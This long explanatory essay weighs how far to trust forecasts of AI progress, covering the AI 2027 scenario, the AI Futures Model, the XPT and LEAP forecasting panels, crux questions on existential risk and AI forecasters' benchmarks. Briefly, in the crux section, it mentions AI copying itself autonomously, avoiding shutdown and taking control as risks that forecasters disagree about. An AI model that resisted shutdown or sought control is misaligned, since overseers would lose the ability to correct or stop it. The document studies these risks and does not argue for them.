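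Grading a scenario also differs from grading a forecast. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of being entirely right, so at least one miss is likely. A scenario's dates also may not be anyone's median forecast. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for a milestone slightly beyond full coding automation was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. A multiplier of 65% therefore doesn't mean that Lifland's forecast was too early. In February 2026, the adjusted date of mid-2028 was still earlier than the median forecasts for full coding automation from Kokotajlo (2029) and Lifland (early 2030s).

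The official can still use AI 2027 to measure how far AI progress is behind the scenario's schedule, even if nobody believed that schedule. But they can project the delay onto later dates only if progress keeps roughly the same speed relative to the scenario, and AI 2027 has most of its acceleration after the period that the February grading covered.

### Three anchors for automated coding

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues make their current forecasts with the AI Futures Model. One of its main outputs is the arrival date of the "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Bio Anchors, the model estimates how much effective compute such a system requires and when a company will have it. Its estimate started from METR's time horizons, whereas Bio Anchors started from the human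 brain.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much a forecast depends on its settings. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, had lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

Extrapolating with a constant doubling time shows the effect of each change. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, so reaching three working years of 2,000 hours each takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes 10.7 doublings, or 43 months at the new rate. The faster doubling time accounts for about 18 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for about 6. METR's data can help estimate the doubling time, but the lower requirement was a judgement about one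 AI model.

In August the team added two more anchors, partly because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If $U$ is today's uplift, $U^*$ is the uplift at the milestone, and the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives $5\log_2 19$, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

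Today's uplift is hard to measure, and the date is sensitive to it. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while METR's study of developers suggested between 1.04 and 1.2 but was probably biased downwards. The formula gives September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and May 2029 with 1.2. The survey numbers imply that the excess doubled every two months. The team used longer doubling times because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend and staff may overrate the help they get.

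The revenue anchor extrapolates the relationship between a leading company's revenue and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster must then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

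Each forecaster chooses weights for the three anchors, and the model uses them to combine the anchors' dates. Forecasters set the weights by judgement because no company has yet built an Automated Coder, so there is no actual date to test the anchors against. The team gives uplift the most weight because it thinks the level needed for the milestone is clearer for uplift than for the other two anchors, and it expects uplift to follow a steadier trend than time horizons.

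All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. It would be stronger evidence if the anchors were independent, but the same people chose the settings for all three, and all three feed into the same model of computing power and research. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, although Lifland saw those of the simple uplift model first. The forecasters also adjusted the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo, for instance, moved his date one month earlier because of the 75% grade for AI 2027. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development, still differed widely:

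| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters use the same model, but their medians are 26 months apart. An official who chose this model for its track record would still have to decide whose settings to use.

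### An early test of the feedback loop

The 2025 indicators provide little evidence about the most important part of AI 2027, the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. A scenario could be right about revenue and benchmarks but wrong about this loop, or the reverse. The first substantial outside evidence on the loop came in November 2026, when METR published a report on Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI.

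Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (METR's total speed-up of 1.9, with 80% of the gain due to AI, gives $1+0.8\times0.9\approx1.7$.) They estimated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier they had judged the scenario too fast, but it now appeared too slow on the measure closest to its central mechanism.

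The finding also counted against the AI Futures Model. Its August version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The team responded by keeping the model and its settings but discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 speed-up in November. In the remaining futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later,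 because AI's effect on research was then growing more slowly than in most of the futures that matched the November speed-up.

Filtering on the speed-up of research is more relevant to the later dates than filtering on a benchmark score would be, but it treats an uncertain estimate as an observation. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the same arithmetic gives AI a contribution of only about 1.24. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says the exact effect of AI is hard to determine. A better filter would give futures more weight the closer they are to 1.7, without excluding the whole lower half of METR's range.

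The filter also can't fix a fault in the model's structure. If the model leaves out a cause of the acceleration, the futures that pass the filter may match November's figure for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave the team somewhat later dates, mostly between July 2027 and mid-2028. All things considered, everyone on the team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

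Cotra's forecast has also moved much earlier than the 2050s. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the records of real work that Naam cites show slower growth than AI 2027 projected, so faster progress on a benchmark index may not carry over fully to long research projects.

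*Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting. It also argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or has no fallback in case development takes longer. For the official, that could mean having basic cyber safeguards ready in 2027 and keeping enough money and staff to maintain them into the 2030s.

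## Choosing human forecasters by their track record

The official's expert panel expects the dangerous cyber capability in 2033, later than either trend line. Analysts can check a panel's record only if somebody wrote down its forecasts at the time. The largest record of forecasts about existential risks, meaning risks that could end or permanently cripple humanity, comes from a tournament held in 2022.

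### A tournament with 38 answers so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives to be accurate and to argue persuasively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future: experts in relevant fields, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts over short periods.

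By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile on a bell curve, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

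The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, an improvement more than five times the gap between the groups. On these questions, an official would have gained far more accuracy by combining people's answers than by choosing which kind of forecaster to ask.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The questions suited simple rules because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks changed quickly, so the no-change rule's good overall score is no reason to use it for AI.

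Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
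|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too thought each outcome less likely than not.

### Accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long run

The Institute also tested whether people who forecast the near future well see the distant future differently from others. It divided the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

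Filtering forecasters by short-run accuracy would therefore have done little to help an official choose among the risk estimates. The estimates from the most accurate quarter, about 42 people, would probably have varied about as much as everyone else's. Planners face the same problem when they filter climate models on global warming but need to know about local rainfall that has little to do with it.

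Forecasts about 2100 can provide evidence on whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, even though none of the questions has resolved. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster's score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. If the event happens, higher probabilities score better, and if it doesn't, lower ones do. So if short-run accuracy is unrelated to the probabilities people state, it will also be unrelated to their scores, whichever way the question resolves.

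That argument requires the true correlation to be near zero, and the data leave some doubt about that. With 169 people, chance can produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. A score on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which pulls correlations towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as $0.3\sqrt{0.25}=0.15$. The score also mixes questions about AI benchmarks, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a link between accuracy on AI and beliefs about AI risk.

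Even the outcome in 2100 will be weak evidence of who judged the risk best, because an event with a 20% probability will fail to occur four times out of five.

People who disagree about 2100 may agree about the next few years, in which case their short-run scores would differ little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These believers also overestimated other participants' forecasts of long-range AI risk. Neither side changed its views much over four months of discussion, although everyone had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing score.

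Some of the same researchers had anticipated this difficulty shortly before the tournament. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### A newer panel and an early scorecard

In June 2025 the Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). On many questions, panelists give a median and a range, so the researchers can separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement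 between people. These two sources each account for about half of the total variation. An official who managed to identify the best expert would eliminate the disagreement but still face that expert's own uncertainty.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. The table combines his figures with the panel's. A blank means that neither source gives a median for that group.

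| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, by 2030 | 75% | | 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | | | 23% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | | $90 billion | | | $100 billion by July |

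The forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath, whose problems resemble ones that a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, but AI systems passed that level in 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most about 2030, but his forecast for 2026 was far too low. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of that year, when the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

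LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In the panel's fourth survey, which ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33%, so the 2026 outcome will be at least that high. Todd instead puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

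A reader's comment under the Institute's post makes the gap between the two figures look less dramatic. The set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, 53% would mean eight, and the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was still too low, but each extra problem solved raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

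The panel's time horizon forecasts were better than Todd's summary suggests. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published the result, 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May. It exceeded the public's median forecast but not yet the experts' or the superforecasters', though more than seven months of the year remained. All three groups probably expected growth that was too slow. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and if it doubled every four months, it would reach a little over six hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast.

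The revenue forecasts were also too low. Todd notes that even AI 2027, the aggressive scenario graded in the previous section, predicted that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

One apparent miss comes mostly from a bad starting figure. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown the panel a starting value of 2% for late 2024, but a revised version of the source paper put that value at about 4.1%. The panel had therefore overestimated growth, forecasting a doubling when the actual increase was about 40%, if the 4.1% and 5.7% figures are comparable.

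The panel's forecasts about famous mathematical problems show how little the choice of group can matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd said 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on fluid flow, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. If it holds up, all the groups' forecasts were too low, and weighting the groups differently would not have corrected the error.

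Other LEAP questions may never clearly measure how well someone forecasts AI progress, because they resolve by the panel's own opinion. For the question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), forecasters predict when more than half of the panelists will agree that it exists, so someone who understood the technology perfectly could still lose points by misjudging colleagues. Readers have already objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* described one such question, and the Institute corrected the description.

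### Should superforecasters count for less on AI?

Superforecasters earned their title on different kinds of questions from those about AI. According to Murphy and colleagues, most finished in the top 2% of a yearly tournament run for a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public site for geopolitical forecasts. Todd's scorecard and the XPT results both suggest that this skill carries over poorly to AI. An official might reasonably consider removing superforecasters from the panel.

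The four AI outcomes in the XPT favour the experts over the superforecasters, but probably less strongly than four independent results would. The experts' probabilities for these outcomes were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Language models generally improved faster than expected, and this probably explains most of the results. If the four outcomes amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent.

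Early grading also makes forecasts of slow progress look worse than forecasts of fast progress. The Olympiad question asked in which year AI would win gold, and it counts against the superforecasters because AI did so in 2025. If AI had not, the question would still be open, and nobody who had expected an early win would have lost points. Todd's scorecard has the same problem. Events in 2026 can show that a forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030.

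Todd's explanation of his own errors also weakens the case for a lasting ranking. He says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did continue, but if it had stopped, the same forecasts would have been too high and more cautious forecasters would have been more accurate. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all depended on which trend held, so a forecaster who guessed that correctly could look skilled on all three.

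Todd was also grading himself, since he had publicly argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to include. He admits to several bad misses, including the 7%, but he is rather generous to the leaders of AI companies. He calls them only a little too optimistic, because what they predicted for the next six months tended to arrive within six to 18 months. A forecast that takes three times as long to come true would be a serious error for an official planning a budget.

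Not everyone underestimated progress. Epoch AI found that in the AI Digest's survey at the start of 2025, the median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and the best FrontierMath score had just jumped from 2% to 24%. LEAP's experts were answering a harder question about 2030.

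The XPT also gives a reason to keep superforecasters, whose forecasts on climate technology were more accurate than the experts'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. An official who drops the superforecasters is therefore partly betting that AI will keep progressing faster than cautious forecasters expect.

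Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than experts have. LEAP asked twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity, a "technology of the century", is level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which more than halved the gap. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. Their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050. If the official had discounted superforecasters to get earlier dates, doing so would now make these dates later.

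Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had forecast inaccurately.

There is little to gain from excluding either superforecasters or experts, because the gap between them is small and has already reversed on some questions. The best argument for discounting superforecasters is that they seem to add little new on AI benchmarks, where both groups mostly erred in the same direction. Even so, the official would do better to take the median of the whole panel and then check whether the panel has allowed for the recent trend. That check could move the 2033 date much more than changing who sits on the panel.

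### Looking for questions that would change minds

Researchers usually score forecasters on whichever questions have resolved. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead looked for near-term questions whose answers would most affect beliefs about long-run risk, and it reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants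 read, debated online and in video calls, and proposed "cruxes", questions that would probably resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk.

To judge a crux, a participant states the probability $q$ that the event will happen, the risk $r_1$ they would believe in if it did, and the risk $r_0$ if it didn't. To be consistent, their current estimate must be

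$$r=q\,r_1+(1-q)\,r_0.$$

In one of the Institute's examples, a concerned participant puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25%. This participant's crux is an event with a 20% chance of happening, which would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% has a different crux, also with a 20% chance, which would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Measured by the expected improvement in the logarithmic score, these cruxes are worth about 5% and 9% as much, respectively, as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a crux about as informative as these.

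A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them much closer together. In an invented example, a concerned participant's estimate is 25% and a sceptic's is 1%, a gap of 24 points. The concerned participant thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 20% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, and would move their estimate to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap would then be 24.5 points if the event happened and 19.5 if it didn't. If the event's true probability is 30%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap is 21 points, down from 24.

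The gap shrinks on average only because the two disagree about how likely the event is. If they gave it the same probability and that probability was correct, then by the formula above the expected gap would stay at 24 points, however they planned to update on the outcome. To bring the camps together, researchers therefore need near-term events to which the camps already assign different probabilities. The XPT suggests that these are scarce, since the people most worried about AI made fairly ordinary short-range forecasts.

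One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said they would respond more to a real demonstration than to theoretical arguments. Concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. For the median pair, the Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

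Otherwise the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for either group, but LEAP and Todd score forecasters largely on questions of that kind. Those scores may help the official estimate when a particular capability will arrive, but they would not have changed these participants' views of existential risk much.

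The participants' expectations about capabilities help explain this. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants considered how often the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of others.

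Eight weeks of argument did little to bring the groups together. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said.

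Readers disagreed about how to interpret the sceptics' resistance. One argued that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, its supporters should trust it less. A concerned participant replied that the Institute had picked these superforecasters for their scepticism, and that several people in the concerned group had equally good or better forecasting records. This objection is serious, because if people were selected for their conclusions, those conclusions aren't independent evidence. However, the sceptics could still have changed their minds, and they didn't.

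Another reader objected to the definition of catastrophe, which leaves out futures where AI takes control but many people survive. He estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the AI-caused existential catastrophes he expected. The Institute had also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years, and the median answers were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The gap was still very large, but a crux for extinction may be a poor crux for a loss of control, so the outcome a decision concerns also affects which outcomes to validate forecasts against.

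The official could use the same method on a smaller scale for the cyber safeguards. The expert panel and the analysts behind the two trend lines would each say how they would change their dates if, for example, no AI system had broken into a realistic defended test network by the end of 2027. If the panel would stay at 2033 whatever the result, waiting for it would not help the official decide between the panel and the trend lines.

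Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project will not resolve until 2030, so neither camp has a meaningful score yet. A crux about dangerous capabilities could resolve earlier, but only if the answer is "yes". More XPT questions also resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Even if one side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030, the Institute leaves open how far people should trust that side's estimate of the risk by 2100.

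## Choosing AI forecasters by benchmark score

The official could also ask an AI forecaster when the dangerous cyber capability will arrive. Most AI forecasters consist of one or more language models, plus software that searches for evidence and combines the models' answers into a probability. They are much cheaper and faster than a panel of experts. Benchmarks rank hundreds of them by accuracy, but mostly on questions about subjects such as share prices, politics and armed conflict. An official who picks the top-ranked system is trusting it to forecast AI because it did well on questions that were mostly about other subjects.

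### How close they are to the best humans

ForecastBench is the main ranking of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from public data series and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, many of which require judgement about one-off events.

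In a test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the AI systems match the humans, partly because there is little human data. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those answers with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts this autumn.

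ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before each forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026) checked how many entries improve on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing better. On the benchmark's index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71 on market questions, while Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters' score rests on only 57 resolved questions.

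The Institute's baseline models scored about 68 when they saw the market price and 51.5 when they didn't. The official's question about cyberattacks probably has no such price to copy. The best systems search the web for evidence, so they should do better than 51.5 without a price, but their published scores don't show by how much.

AI systems have also done well in Metaculus tournaments. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026) reports that an agent from Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer cup. Its author works with Preseen but compares these results to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests. In earlier seasons, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat every bot, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026).

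The best AI forecasters are probably close to skilled humans on short-range questions about world events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench's resolved questions skew towards the shortest horizons, so the benchmark provides less evidence about longer-range forecasting.

### More capable models, worse forecasts of growth

Merrill and colleagues tested whether more capable language models are always better forecasters, which would let the official choose the model with the highest ECI. The test used simulated games of Freeciv, in which civilisations found cities, raise taxes and fight wars. The researchers stopped each game partway and gave 28 language models a written report on it. The models forecast six quantities, such as the size of a treasury or the number of cities, by giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. Every game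 was new, so no model could have seen the outcome in its training data.

More capable models did worse on CRPS at the longest horizon (correlation of −0.42) but better on the Brier score (+0.45), as noted in the first section. At the shortest horizon, they did better on CRPS too (+0.67).

The researchers found the cause by scoring each percentile separately. They looked at the four quantities that often fall during a game, such as the treasury, which lost more than 40% of its peak value in 91% of games. For these, more capable models gave better 90th percentiles at the shortest horizon (+0.78) but worse ones at the longest (−0.57). Capability made little difference to the 10th percentiles. The more capable models had raised their upper estimates in line with the growth in these quantities. When a war or other shock ended that growth, the estimates were far above the outcome, which the CRPS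 penalises.

The more capable models gave wider ranges, and their 90th percentiles came closer to exceeding the outcome 90% of the time, as they should, so this isn't ordinary overconfidence. But a higher 90th percentile helps only in the less common cases where the outcome is very high. More often, the outcome stayed near the middle of the range, far below the raised estimates, and in the average score these misses outweighed the gains from the very high outcomes.

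Merrill and colleagues then repeated the test on other series, mostly giving the models unlabelled numbers. The table shows the correlation between capability and CRPS performance at long horizons. A negative value means that more capable models did worse.

| Series | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv games | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention halts | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
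| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006 | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 | Not significant |

More capable models were better at forecasting the straight-line series, so a sudden drop isn't enough to cause the problem; the growth before it also has to accelerate. The effect did not appear for influenza, which is also an epidemic disease but has outbreaks that overshoot much less than severe measles outbreaks.

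The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had broken, so these series can't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The measles data are better for this because they cover 1,339 outbreaks not chosen for severity. But each measles series starts early in an outbreak and continues past the peak, so the growth always ends within the forecast period.

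Telling the models what the numbers were helped in some cases. Giving them the country and start date of a COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, one sentence saying that the data described a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although models correctly described the crisis when answering 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation, but it reduced the effect for house prices.

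The 28 models differ in many ways besides capability. To isolate the effects of size and assistant training, the researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On the simulated epidemics, this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never did so on straight-line growth without a drop. Both size and assistant training therefore seem to contribute to the worse scores, at least in this model family.

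### How two forecasts can swap places

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. The leading AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, and two forecasters predict what the record will be a year later. The cautious forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will still be 16 hours and a 50% chance that it will be 40 hours. The bold one gives 10% to 16 hours, 40% to 40 hours and 50% to 200 hours. One yes-or-no question is whether the record will pass 20 hours.

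| | Chance of passing 20 hours | Brier score if it does | CRPS if the record is 30 hours | CRPS if the record is 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecast | 50% | 0.25 | 6 | 166 |
| Bold forecast | 90% | 0.01 | 48 | 40 |

If growth slows and the record reaches 30 hours, the bold forecast has the better Brier score but a CRPS eight times as high. Nearly all of that CRPS comes from its 50% probability on 200 hours. The Brier score doesn't reflect this error because the yes-or-no question counts both 40 hours and 200 hours as "yes".

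Changing the threshold may not solve the problem. Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds on the measles data at 16 weeks, from low to high case counts, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every one.

If growth continues to 200 hours, the bold forecast scores better on both metrics. If 30 and 200 hours are the only possible outcomes, the bold forecast has the better expected CRPS whenever the chance of continued growth is more than about 25%. To choose between the forecasters, the official needs an estimate of how likely the trend is to break, and neither score provides one.

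### Would the same happen with AI progress?

AI capabilities have grown fast enough to resemble the series in which capable models did badly, but on most measures that growth hasn't broken. Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that never breaks, but their short-range results suggest that more capable models would forecast well while the growth lasts. For measles forecasts two weeks ahead, for example, when most outbreaks were still growing, the correlation was +0.64.

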